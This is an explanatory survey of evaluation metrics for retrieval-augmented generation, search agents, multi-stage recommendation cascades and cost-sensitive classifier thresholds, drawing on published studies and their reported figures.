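The test also suits UDCG, because it ranks abstentions above wrong answers and UDCG consists of probabilities of abstaining. Trappolini and colleagues also picked the best five of the 25 passages for each question, once by relevance labels and once by utility. With Llama 70B, choosing by utility raised correct answers only from 78.4% to 80.2%, but it cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%. That could be very valuable in medicine or law, though an assistant that has to answer every question would probably gain less.

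UDCG requires relevance labels and the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It scores each passage separately, so it misses cases where two passages answer a question only in combination, or where the second repeats the first. A model that can already answer a question without the passages may do so despite the instruction to abstain, which would make every passage for that question look distracting. Amiraz and colleagues avoid this by comparing passages only within a question, but averaging UDCG over many questions can reintroduce the problem.

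### Checking that the answer reaches the prompt

Recall measures what the retriever returned, but the language model may receive less, because many systems cut or select text to fit a budget, a step called packing. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, proposes checking the packed text with a metric called answer-in-context, which equals 1 if a reference answer appears there word for word and 0 otherwise.

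The main experiment used 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. A model with 3 billion parameters received at most 160 tokens of evidence, roughly 120 words. Bala tried several packing methods on the same questions and correlated each metric with F1. The correlation was 0.50 for answer-in-context and 0.31 for recall@5. Average F1 was 0.60 when the answer was in the prompt and 0.12 when it wasn't.

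A model unsurprisingly does better when its context contains the answer, so Bala also tested whether answer-in-context explains any variation in F1 that recall doesn't. On HotpotQA, Recall@5 alone explained 8.5% of the variation. Adding answer-in-context raised this by 17 percentage points, to 25.7%. On two similar collections, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gains were 23 and 27 points.

Bala then looked only at cases where the retriever had found every relevant document. Packing had lost the answer in 27% of them, and average F1 was 0.20 in those cases, compared with 0.61 in the rest. Each case pairs one question with one packing method, so the same question appears several times, and a poor packing method raises the 27% figure. In a minority of the cases counted as lost, the packed text still contained the answer in different wording.

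Two further comparisons changed the packing deliberately:

| Change in packing | Effect on answer-in-context | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in text from more of the relevant documents (2WikiMultiHopQA) | −0.007 | −0.008, not significant |
| Compress the text by deleting words, instead of selecting whole snippets (HotpotQA) | −0.243 | −0.125 |

Bala takes both results as confirmation that packing affects accuracy through answer-in-context. They fit that account, but text with missing words is also harder to read, which may explain some of the accuracy lost under compression.

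Deliberately improving the metric also worked. A packing method that balanced relevance, coverage of the question's terms and variety of sources scored 0.051 higher on F1 than filling the budget with the most relevant snippets, and it used slightly fewer tokens. The advantage held for models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, compared with a simple hand-tuned rule, the method was no better in 12 of 14 comparisons, better in one and worse in one.

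A budget of 160 tokens is extremely tight. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (Dallaire, 2025) describes a system for searching scientific papers in which a single candidate averaged about 515 tokens, including the question and labels. A system with room for 20 such passages may discard nothing, in which case the retrieved and packed text are the same and most of the metric's advantage disappears. It is therefore worth checking a system's budget before expecting it to lose 27% of answers in packing.

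Answer-in-context also has weaknesses at any budget. A short answer such as "1980" can appear by coincidence, and distractors don't lower the score. Long answers almost never appear word for word, so Bala offers a graded version that measures the largest share of the answer's words found within a short stretch of text. This version had a correlation of 0.32 with F1 on a set of expert questions where the strict version was always 0.

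### Recall of the nearest neighbours

Vector databases have a metric that is also called recall@k but measures something else. Comparing a question's vector with every stored vector is slow, so most databases use an index that finds the nearest ones approximately. Engineers then measure

$$\text{index recall@}k=\frac{\text{number of the }k\text{ exact nearest neighbours that the index returned}}{k}$$

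Index recall does not take relevance into account. Suppose only one passage answers the question, and it is the third nearest. If the index returns four of the ten exact neighbours, including that one, index recall is 0.4 but ordinary recall is 1. If the passage is instead the fiftieth nearest, a perfect index has an index recall of 1 but returns ten passages that do not answer the question.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, deliberately lowered index recall to measure the effect on answers. They started with the ten exact nearest passages for each question and replaced up to six of them with the next nearest. Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers from each set, and a language model graded them out of 10. As index recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4, the average grade on HotpotQA stayed between 9.13 and 9.19. The average grade varied by no more than 0.12 on any of the five collections. Measures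 of similarity to a reference answer changed slightly more, by at most about 6%.

They suggest judging an index by distance instead. If $d_i$ is the distance from the question to its $i$-th true neighbour and $\tilde d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th passage returned, their metric is

$$\frac{1}{\text{Ratio@}k}=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde d_i/d_i}$$

The new metric stays near 1 when the returned passages are almost as close as the true neighbours. In separate speed tests with 100 neighbours, five types of index needed, on average, between 1.9 and 9.4 times as many distance calculations to reach 0.95 on index recall as on the new metric.

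They also conclude that the new metric predicts answer quality far better, with errors below 3% against roughly 30% for index recall. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because answer quality barely changed in the experiment and a metric that always returned 1 would have done about as well. A useful test would include retrieval bad enough to make the answers worse.

The replacements were also mild, since the eleventh passage is often nearly as good as the tenth, and the collections held only 3,358 to 78,675 passages. If the closest passages usually stayed in the set, the most useful text was rarely missing. The experiment had no condition without passages, so we can't tell how much the answers depended on retrieval. A real index may work well on most questions and very badly on a few. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis cite a case study in which systems with similar average index recall gave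 noticeably different answers.

The result is a good reason to ask whether a resource-intensive increase in index recall from 0.95 to 0.99 improves any answers, but it doesn't justify accepting a drop in the share of relevant passages found.

### Do stronger models resist distractors?

Much of this evidence comes from small open models and short factual questions. Dallaire hypothesises that better models have outgrown the problem, but doesn't test this. He leaves distractors out of his main metric, which compares the retrieved passages with the best set available for the question, regardless of order. For models that are easily distracted, he suggests also reporting Harm@K, the share of passages with a grade of 1 or 2 out of 5. But Harm@K counts a harmless passage about something else the same as a hard distractor, even though the difference mattered for the six models.

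Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Lost in the Noise*. They had a language model write a misleading passage for each question and compared the tested models' scores with and without that passage.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
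| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors on all three collections. With distractors, it had by far the largest losses on two of them, while its score on the third barely changed. Adding a random document lowered its MuSiQue score by less than 3 points, so the misleading content caused the losses. But these distractors are artificial and probably worse than what a retriever usually finds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. The results show that accuracy without distractors is a poor guide to robustness, but they don't show how badly a current model would do with ordinary search results.

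Some models are too weak for retrieval to help. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that adding passages made models of up to 3 billion parameters fail questions they had answered correctly without them, and that good passages did this about as often as noisy ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.0% on 200 questions without retrieval and 16.5% with BM25. No retrieval metric would show this effect, which is a good reason to also test answers without passages.

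Hard distractors are only part of the problem with long prompts. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave Phi-2, a small model, one passage containing the answer and 19 that BM25 had ranked highly but that lacked it. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 52.5% with the right passage alone to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of the 19 distractors with unrelated passages of the same length raised the share to 30.5%, recovering 6 of the 28 percentage points lost. With another small model and longer passages, the replacement recovered none of the loss. Four hard distractors remained in each prompt, but the number of passages probably accounts for much of the loss.

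### Search agents

A search agent writes its own queries, looks at the results and searches again if it needs to, so one bad search matters less. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, tested nine language models as agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions and about 100,000 documents. Every agent searched with BM25. Each search returned up to 1,000 documents, but the agent initially saw excerpts from only five and had to ask for more. Hsu and colleagues could therefore measure recall both for all the documents returned and for those whose excerpts the agent saw.

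| Model | Recall, documents returned | Recall, excerpts seen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 58.2% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 43.3% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 | 90.5% | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 73.6% | 83.1% |

Across all nine models, the correlation between recall of returned documents and accuracy is almost zero. The correlation between recall of excerpts seen and accuracy is about 0.45, although nine models are too few to rely on that figure. Haiku's recall was high partly because it searched about 32 times per question, while Opus searched about 7 times. An agent's recall partly measures how many times it searches, so it is a bad way to compare agents that use different language models.

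It works much better for comparing retrievers with the same language model. BM25 has two settings that control how it treats repeated words and long documents, and the usual values suit short passages. Hsu and colleagues adjusted them for the long documents in this collection and tested the change on 100 questions with GPT-5.4. Recall of returned documents rose from 84.6% to 95.7%, recall of excerpts seen from 50.7% to 70.4%, and accuracy from 64% to 82%. Lengthening the list from 50 to 1,000 documents per search kept raising the recall of returned documents, but the agent saw no more of the evidence.

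Other results on the same benchmark also show that agents still benefit from better retrieval. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* that reranking consistently improved recall and accuracy and reduced the number of searches. With gpt-oss-20b and BM25, their best reranker raised accuracy from 57% to 69%. *AgentIR* (2026) describes a retriever that also reads the agent's reasoning. It raised accuracy by 17.6 points over an ordinary vector-based retriever of the same size, with fewer searches.

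In other systems the choice of retriever makes little difference. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes an agent that narrows the documents with an exact logical query, then orders them with a vector-based model. Accuracy ranged only from 34.6% to 38.0% across six different vector-based models. The ordering mattered less because the logical query had already determined which pages were eligible. By contrast, *SAGE* (2026) includes an agent that searches only 1.1 to 1.2 times per question, and its results depend mainly on the first query and the retriever, much as in ordinary RAG.

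A team should also measure recall on queries its agent writes. Meng and colleagues found that agents tend to write keywords and quoted phrases, whereas many vector-based retrievers were trained on full questions. BM25 beat the newer neural retrievers in most of their tests on short passages, and rewriting the agent's queries as questions substantially improved the neural retrievers' results. A team that tests with neatly written questions could therefore choose the wrong retriever.

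### Which metric to use

The right metric depends on the decision the team has to make and on what it can afford to run.

| Decision | Metric | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a vector index | Index recall or 1/Ratio | Stored queries and an exact search | Whether the passages are relevant |
| Choosing a retriever | Recall at the number of passages the model will receive | Labelled passages | Distractors and losses in packing |
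| Fitting text into a tight budget | Answer-in-context | Reference answers | Distractors and paraphrased answers |
| Choosing a reranker or the number of passages | UDCG | Labelled passages and output probabilities | How passages work together |
| Changing the language model or approving a launch | Graded answers, with and without retrieval | A full run and a reliable grader | Which component caused an error |

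For ordinary RAG, a team should first work out the cost of testing with full answers, which may be less than it expects. At the prices Dallaire lists for November 2025, sending GPT-5 ten passages of 500 tokens for each of 1,000 questions costs $6.25. Testing 20 configurations would cost $125, plus the cost of writing and grading the answers. At that price, the team should choose a configuration by the quality of its answers and use the cheaper metrics mainly to find out why it did better. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 70%, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the team should use the same questions for every configuration and give little weight to a one-point lead.

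Agents cost more to evaluate. Running Hsu and colleagues' 830 questions once cost between $29 and $292, depending on the language model, so testing 20 configurations could cost nearly $6,000. It therefore makes sense to screen retrievers by recall on the agent's stored queries, counting only the passages the agent would see, and then generate full answers with the best two or three. One or two lower-ranked retrievers should also be tested on full answers, since otherwise the team won't learn whether its screening metric rejects good ones.

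UDCG is most worthwhile when a team wants to compare many selections from the same passages and wrong answers have serious consequences. A passage's utility depends only on the question, the passage and the language model, so the team can score 25 passages per question once and then compare any number of rerankers without running the model again. If the team can't get the model's output probabilities, precision is a better substitute than nDCG when the number of passages is fixed. If the team changes the language model, it needs to recalculate the utility scores and test again how many passages to send.

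## Measuring one stage of a recommendation or search system

A large shop or video app has to choose from millions or billions of items in a fraction of a second, so it uses a cascade, a sequence of stages that narrows many candidates to the few that users see. *Rethinking the Role of Pre-ranking in Large-scale E-Commerce Searching System* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the cascade that the Chinese company Alibaba uses for Taobao Search. Candidate retrieval reduces billions of products to hundreds of thousands. A light early ranker, the pre-ranker, keeps a few thousand of those. The full ranker and a re-ranker then choose the tens of products that shoppers see. In advertising, the last stage is usually an auction.

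The pre-ranker has to score hundreds of times more products than the full ranker in the same time. Like the retriever in a RAG system, it compares vectors, so the system can compute the product vectors in advance. The full ranker processes the user and product details together, which is more accurate but needs a new calculation for every user-product pair.

### Training on items that users never saw

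A ranker learns from items that users saw, because only those can collect clicks and purchases. Retrieval models usually learn to tell items users chose from others sampled across the whole catalogue. Teams have trained most pre-rankers on the ranker's data and evaluated them with the ranker's metric, AUC on items already shown. But the items a pre-ranker must choose from are mostly unlike those users see, a mismatch called sample selection bias.

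Suppose people who search for "phone" see ten phones and tend to buy the cheaper ones. A pre-ranker that ranks items only by price, cheapest first, will have a high AUC on those ten. But the hundreds of thousands of candidates also include cases and chargers, which are cheaper than any phone, so the pre-ranker will fill its 3,000 places with them. A pre-ranker that separated phones from accessories perfectly but ordered the phones at random would have an AUC of only about 0.5 on the shown items. Yet it would send a far better set to the full ranker, which could then put the phones in order.

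One alternative to AUC is the hit rate, the share of purchased products that are among the 3,000 the pre-ranker sends to the next stage. On stored data from the search engine, the pre-ranker now in use always scores 100%, because users could buy only products it had let through. A new model is therefore penalised for differing from the old one. Zhang and colleagues solve this with the all-scenario hit rate, which adds purchases that the same people made elsewhere on Taobao, for instance through recommendations or ads, and matches each to a related search. The match has to be strict, or a purchase of apples could be linked to a search for an iPhone.

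They also added 10 products to the training data for each search that had reached the ranker but were not shown to the user, and 40 that the pre-ranker had rejected. The table shows what each addition contributed. Sales figures are the gain in the total value of goods sold, measured online.

| Pre-ranker and training data | All-scenario hit rate | AUC on shown items | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, shown items only | 85.5% | 90.1% | baseline |
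| New model, shown items only | 87.3% | 89.4% | +0.3% |
| New model, shown and rejected items | 90.4% | 87.5% | +0.8% |
| New model, shown items and those that reached the ranker | 91.1% | 88.9% | +1.0% |
| New model, all of these | 92.5% | 87.1% | +1.2% |

A team that judged the new model by AUC would have rejected it. The paper reports sales, hit rate and AUC for 16 versions of the pre-ranker. Across these, sales have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the hit rate and −0.69 with AUC. The three weakest versions account for much of the difference. Among the other 13, the correlations are 0.84 and −0.08, so the hit rate still predicts sales well and AUC hardly at all. Most of the 16 are the final model with one part removed or changed, and the paper gives no margins of error for sales, so the hit rate might predict sales less well for an unrelated design.

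### Agreement with the later ranker

A pre-ranker can also be scored by how closely it agrees with the full ranker. *UniRec* (2026) measures the share of the full ranker's top ten items that are among the 50 the pre-ranker keeps. It calls this ASH, but Zhang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their hit rate. It also reports Kendall's τ, which is the share of item pairs that the two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

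| Metric for an early stage | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on shown items | Order among items that users saw | Ignores items that never reached the screen |
| Agreement with the later ranker | Whether the ranker's favourites get through | Treats the ranker's mistakes as correct |
| Survival of purchased items | Whether products that people bought get through | Favours the current system unless some purchases come from elsewhere |

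Agreement between the pre-ranker and the ranker matters because there is no benefit in passing the ranker a product that it will put in 800th place. But making agreement the goal is risky. The ranker was trained on items that users were shown, so its scores for other items are partly guesswork, and a pre-ranker trained to copy those scores inherits the errors. This creates a direct feedback loop that makes the errors hard to detect, because items that both models wrongly reject never collect the clicks that would correct either one.

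Zhang and colleagues tested how much it helps to train the new pre-ranker to match the ranker's scores. Without score matching, the pre-ranker raised sales by 0.9%. Matching scores on shown items increased the gain to 1.2%, although the hit rate stayed at 92.5%. Matching them on unseen items as well improved AUC but lowered the hit rate to 92.0% and the sales gain to 1.1%. The drop in the sales gain is small, but its direction fits the explanation that the ranker's scores are good training targets for items on which it has data.

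The simple pre-ranker was better than the full ranker at choosing a set of several thousand products. By the all-scenario hit rate, the ranker was better only for sets smaller than about 2,000. By the hit rate for search purchases alone, it was better for sets of up to 3,000. To test which was right, Zhang and colleagues passed either 2,500 or 3,000 products to the ranker for 30 days. Sales were 0.3% higher with 2,500, as expected from the all-scenario hit rate. One comparison is weak evidence about the metric, but it shows that sending more candidates to a stronger model can make the outcome worse.

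### Candidate generators trained independently

Retrieval is often the work of several candidate generators, each with its own method or its own part of the catalogue. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, study the simplest version. Each generator proposes one item from its pool, and a ranker shows one of the proposals to the user. The loss, or regret, over $T$ recommendations splits exactly into two parts:

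$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^*-r_t)=\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^*-\tilde r_t)}_{\text{generators}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\tilde r_t-r_t)}_{\text{ranker}}$$

Here $r_t^*$ is the reward (a click, for instance) from the best item in the catalogue, $\tilde r_t$ is the reward from the best item proposed, and $r_t$ is the reward from the item shown.

Hron and colleagues prove that training the ranker on its own is fairly safe. Some learning methods have a limit on regret that holds for any set of options, including options picked by generators, but there is no such guarantee for training the generators themselves. Hron and colleagues consider two common ways of training them, either on feedback about every item or only on feedback about items in their own pool. For each, they construct a case in which a system trained that way keeps losing reward at a constant rate, however much data it collects,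 while the other way works.

In one case, a generator must choose between items B and C, and item A belongs to another pool. The average rewards are 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The generator uses few features, and its simple model can only predict $u$ for B, $v$ for C and $-v$ for A. Trained on its own items, it learns $u=0.5$ and $v=1$, and correctly proposes C. Trained on all three, it has to find one $v$ that suits both A and C. The best compromise is

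$$v=\frac{1-0.25}{2}=0.375$$

so it proposes B, and the ranker never gets the chance to show C.

In the opposite case, the generator cannot distinguish an item outside its pool from the best item inside it. Feedback on the outside item then helps the generator recognise the best one, and training only on its own pool loses that evidence. Both problems arise when the pools differ and the model is too simple to fit every item. Such a model must make errors on some items, and the choice of training data determines whether those errors affect the item it proposes.

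This proof shows only that harm can occur. It uses linear models and pools chosen to cause harm, and Hron and colleagues acknowledge that they had no production system to test. In their simulations, however, a two-stage system did much better than any of its generators alone, because the ranker had all the features. When about 10% of items are equally good, even ten generators picking at random from separate pools will propose at least one of those items about 65% of the time. Adding generators can therefore make up for weak ones, but it gives the ranker more work.

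They address this by letting the system learn which generator should specialise in which items. On Amazon product data, this improved precision and recall for the top five in most settings, but sometimes did worse than random pools when there were only 100 training examples per item. In *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020) found that an exploration method that is nearly optimal for a single stage can lose reward at a constant rate in a two-stage system.

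### Whether a generator should run at all

Users who click on a generator's suggestions might have clicked on something else without it, so counting those clicks doesn't measure what the generator adds. In *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured what was added by the generators that propose shopping content when someone opens a picture on Pinterest. For a small share of traffic, the system decided at random, with equal probability, whether to run them.

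| Event | Generators off | Generators on | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving shopping content | 1.50% | 2.22% | +48% |
| Long visit to a shop's page | 0.59% | 0.83% | +41% |
| Saving anything | 34.87% | 33.97% | −2.6% |

The last column divides the change by the rate with the generators off. Hou and colleagues instead divide by the rate with the generators on, so they report increases of 32.4% and 28.9% for the first two events.

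The generators greatly increased shopping activity. But people saved fewer pictures overall, perhaps because shopping content crowded out pictures they preferred, or because they left for a shop's website and didn't return. The data over-represent people interested in shopping and pictures related to it, so the effect on an average visit may differ.

The useful quantity for a request $r$ is the uplift, the change in the probability of a good outcome $m$ caused by running the generators:

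$$\Delta_m(r)=P(m\mid \text{on},r)-P(m\mid \text{off},r)$$

Hou and colleagues trained a model to estimate the causal effect of running the generators, but the difference between two uncertain predictions was too noisy for production. The live system instead runs the generators when the predicted chance of a shopping outcome with them on exceeds a threshold. This prediction doesn't measure that effect, because some of those users would have shopped anyway. The team can still measure the causal effect of any threshold from the randomised data, by keeping only the stored requests where the random decision matches the one the threshold would have made and averaging their outcomes.

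This offline replay predicted a 78.5% cut in how often the generators would run, close to the 77.4% cut in the live test. This was easy to predict because the threshold directly controls how often they run. Hou and colleagues trust the replay to predict the direction of effects on whole sessions, but not their exact size.

In the best live test, the generators ran about 40% less often. Saves on that page rose by 1.10%, and sessions with activity such as saving rose by 0.46% across the site, with no significant change in the main shopping measure. A more aggressive version cut the generators' use by up to 85%, again with no significant change in shopping sessions. The abstract mentions the 85% cut alongside the gains, but the gains came from the 40% version. AUC was little help in developing the model because it was already 0.97 for one of the main outcomes and hardly responded to changes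 near the threshold, where the decisions are made.

### Treating earlier scores as noisy evidence

Many re-rankers ignore the scores that earlier stages gave each item. In *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat those scores as noisy measurements of what the user wants. During training, a second model generates realistic but misleading scores, and the re-ranker learns to recover the user's actual response from them.

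On three public datasets, this raised nDCG for the top six items by 4 to 14 points over a standard re-ranker. Most of the gain came from using the earlier scores at all, since simply adding them as an input, in the best of three ways, achieved at least 80% of it on each dataset. The advantage also shrank with a better retriever, from 4.8 points to 1.3 on film ratings, much as other re-rankers help less when retrieval improves.

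Mao and colleagues then ran an A/B test on a video platform, where the re-ranker picks six videos from 50. They used the predicted chance that someone would watch for more than three seconds as the earlier score. The number of videos watched rose by 1.09%, while total watch time fell by 0.09% and time in the app by 0.01%, but neither decrease was significant. The re-ranker therefore improved the outcome that its input predicted but did not measurably increase time spent. They also report 0.01% more daily users over the long term, marking the increase as significant in a table but calling it nearly significant in the text.

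A re-ranker that corrects earlier scores can form a correction cascade with the model that produces them, so the two need testing together.

### Training the stages together

Joint training replaces each stage's goal with a shared one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, use the probability that an item survives the whole cascade. If stage 1 keeps an item with probability $p_1$ and stage 2 with probability $p_2$, they approximate its survival by $P=p_1p_2$ and apply log loss to it:

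$$-\,[\,y\ln(p_1p_2)+(1-y)\ln(1-p_1p_2)\,]$$

where $y$ is 1 for items that should reach the user. Real stages keep an item or drop it, which gives training nothing to adjust gradually. Wang and colleagues therefore use a soft version of sorting, in which each item has some probability of taking each rank.

The stages affect each other through the second half of the loss. For an unwanted item, the gradient pushing stage 1 to lower $p_1$ has size $p_2/(1-p_1p_2)$. If $p_1$ is 0.5, this is 0.11 when the ranker will almost certainly reject the item ($p_2=0.1$) and 1.64 when the ranker is likely to let it through ($p_2=0.9$). Training therefore pushes the retriever hardest to reject the bad items that the ranker would miss, and a retriever trained alone cannot learn which items those are. For wanted items, the logarithm splits into $\ln p_1+\ln p_2$, so each stage learns separately. Wang and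 colleagues also add a loss for each stage, because the shared loss can give too little guidance early in training.

They compared training methods on RecFlow, a public dataset with records from every stage of a real recommender. These are the results for a three-stage cascade:

| | Each stage trained on its usual data | Separate goals, data from every stage | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | 97.1% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
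| Retrieval nDCG | 0.635 | 0.630 | 0.576 |
| Pre-ranking nDCG | 0.638 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| Ranking nDCG | 0.571 | 0.643 | 0.602 |
| Recall of the whole cascade | 71.9% | 73.2% | 73.9% |

Of the three training methods, separate training produced the best retriever by both of the retriever's metrics, but the worst cascade. Joint training produced the best cascade, although its nDCG was lower at every stage than when the models were trained on the same data with separate goals. The shared goal only measures whether an item survives, so training did not reward the models for ordering the surviving items correctly. The lower nDCG could matter in a product that shows users items in the ranker's order.

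About two-thirds of the improvement came from the extra data and only the last 0.7 points from the joint method. A company that can't train its stages together can still get much of the benefit by storing a sample of the items each stage rejects.

Wang and colleagues then tested the method for 15 days in the advertising system of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Revenue rose by 4.1% and conversions by 1.6%, compared with training each stage towards its own goal on data from every stage. They trained only retrieval and pre-ranking jointly, because preparing matching records and deploying models across all four stages would have taken too much engineering work. In the two-stage public test, joint training took only about 1% longer than the ordinary method and used almost the same memory.

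Training stages together doesn't guarantee that they agree. In *UniRec*'s tests, also on RecFlow, a method that trained the pre-ranker and ranker jointly, with no explicit term for agreement, reached a τ of 0.48. A method that trained only the pre-ranker but aligned it with the ranker's order reached 0.52. *UniRec* combines joint training with alignment and reached 0.60, which means the two models ordered about 80% of pairs the same way.

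### One model in place of the cascade

Kuaishou has gone further with OneRec, which generates recommendations directly. Each video has three codes, from coarse to fine. A single model takes the user's history as input and generates the codes of videos to recommend, much as a language model generates words. A reward model, trained to predict what users will like, guides further training. *OneRec* (2025), the first paper on the system, notes that earlier generative models were used only for retrieval because they were less accurate than a well-designed cascade.

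According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec handled about 25% of requests in Kuaishou's two main apps and raised time spent by 0.54% in one and 1.24% in the other. It cost 10.6% as much to operate as the old pipeline, although it used ten times the computation of the earlier recommendation model. Over half of the old pipeline's serving resources went to communication and storage, and its ranking model used the hardware inefficiently.

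Those gains depended on having the reward model pick the best of the generated videos. Without this step, time spent rose by only 0.01% and 0.06%. So nearly all of the gain in time spent came from adding a selector after the generator, which makes the system a short cascade again. The cost saving is therefore the stronger argument for the single model. Kuaishou's *OneLoc* (2025), a generative system for local shops and services, reports a much larger effect. In a one-week test with 10% of traffic, sales were 21.0% higher and orders 17.9% higher than with the existing cascade. But *OneLoc* also models location in a new way, so it is unclear from this test how much of the increase came from removing the stages.

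Most systems reported in 2026 combine the two approaches. *OneRanker* (2026) describes an advertising system for Weixin Channels, a Chinese video platform, in which one model replaces retrieval and pre-ranking and passes 500 ads to the existing full ranker. Leaving the ranker unchanged makes the A/B result easier to interpret. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a slower reasoning model that retrieves items on its own and also improves OneRec's results. In a ten-day test on part of Kuaishou's local services, doing both brought in more revenue than doing either alone.

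A single model makes some ordinary controls harder to apply. In a cascade, a team that wants to show more new videos can reserve a fixed number of places for a generator of new videos. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) restores this kind of control at Kwai Brazil, a related app, by adding separate outputs for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with its own quota. Compared with the single-output version, time spent per device rose by 0.37% and the measure for new videos by 2.09%. The ranking and re-ranking stages stayed in place. Pinterest similarly kept the threshold separate from the model. Hou and colleagues think it is worth giving up full end-to-end learning so that product teams can inspect the trade-off and change the threshold without retraining.

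Faults are also harder to locate in a generative model than in a cascade. Engineers can look up the stage at which a cascade dropped a good item, but a generative model leaves no list of the items it rejected. With OneRec, they can at least store the generated videos before the reward model chooses among them, then check whether a good video was never generated or was lost in the selection. Models trained jointly but deployed separately, as in Kuaishou's advertising system, still produce a list at each stage, but the team has to launch them and roll them back as a pair.

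Mao and colleagues, several of whom work at Kuaishou, wrote in 2025 that there was still no evidence that either approach is better in general. A company whose cascade works can start by storing rejected items and measuring how many of the items that users bought through other routes survive the stage, which is much cheaper than replacing the cascade. It will also need both to judge a replacement fairly, because stored clicks favour the items that the old cascade showed.

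## Measuring classifiers, perception models and reward models by their effect downstream

A stage in a search or recommendation system passes on a list of items, while other components trigger an action. A classifier's score can block a payment, a detected object can make a car brake, and a reward model's scores train a language model. Two errors that count equally in a component's metric can then have very different consequences.

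### A fraud filter

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs the bank $500, and each false alarm costs $10 in staff time. The bank uses model A and is considering model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 30% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Frauds missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 210 | 30 |
| Total cost | 7,100 dollars | 15,300 dollars |

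F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Compared with model A, model B more than doubles precision and raises F1 by over half, but it also more than doubles the bank's loss. Accuracy is even more misleading. It is 97.8% for A and 99.4% for B, while a filter that never stopped anything would score 99% and cost the bank 50,000 dollars.

Model B avoids 180 false alarms but misses 20 more frauds, so it is cheaper only if a miss costs less than nine times as much as a false alarm. Here a miss costs 50 times as much, so the bank can reject B without knowing either cost precisely.

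But B may be the better model. It may just stop payments at a higher score than A does, and with a lower threshold it might catch more frauds than A for the same number of false alarms. The bank should compare the models with each set to the threshold that costs the bank least.

### Setting the threshold from costs

If a payment has probability $p$ of being fraudulent, letting it through costs $500p$ dollars on average and stopping it costs $10(1-p)$. Stopping it is cheaper when

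$$p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}=\frac{10}{10+500}\approx 0.02$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. The bank should stop any payment with more than about a 2% chance of fraud, although nearly all the payments close to that threshold are genuine. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), which uses this formula for financial risk, warns that it works only if the probabilities are calibrated. A team that recalibrates a score must also update any fixed threshold, as the lender's review team found.

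*From Data to Decision* (2025) applies the same formula to failures in optical networks and describes the result as achieving the best F1, which it generally doesn't. For fraud detection, F1 is twice the number of frauds caught, divided by the number of payments stopped plus the total number of frauds. Stopping one more payment with fraud probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.70, the threshold is 0.35, almost 18 times the one that minimises cost.

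If the scores aren't calibrated, a team can search for the threshold directly. In *SecureBank* (2025), the researchers tried every score in a validation set as the threshold for a fraud detector and kept the one with the lowest total cost, assuming that a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. They fixed the threshold before the final test. It gave 34 false alarms and 13 misses, a cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684 units. The validation set contained only 98 frauds, so a few unusual ones could have moved the threshold.

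The threshold also depends on how common fraud was in the training data. Teams often train on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments because real frauds are rare. A model trained this way outputs fraud probabilities that are far too high for ordinary traffic. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying the odds implied by the score by the real odds of fraud, then dividing by the odds in the training data. For the bank, the real odds are 1 to 99 and the training odds are 1 to 1, so the 2% threshold becomes a raw score of about 0.66. If the bank applied 0.02 to the raw scores, it would stop far too many genuine payments.

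Costs can also differ from case to case. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) makes this point about customers who might leave a company. If missing a fraud costs the bank the amount of the payment, the threshold for flagging a payment should be 33% for 20 dollars and 0.2% for 5,000 dollars. The evaluation should then add up the money lost rather than measure recall, which counts both frauds equally.

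### Training on the cost of decisions

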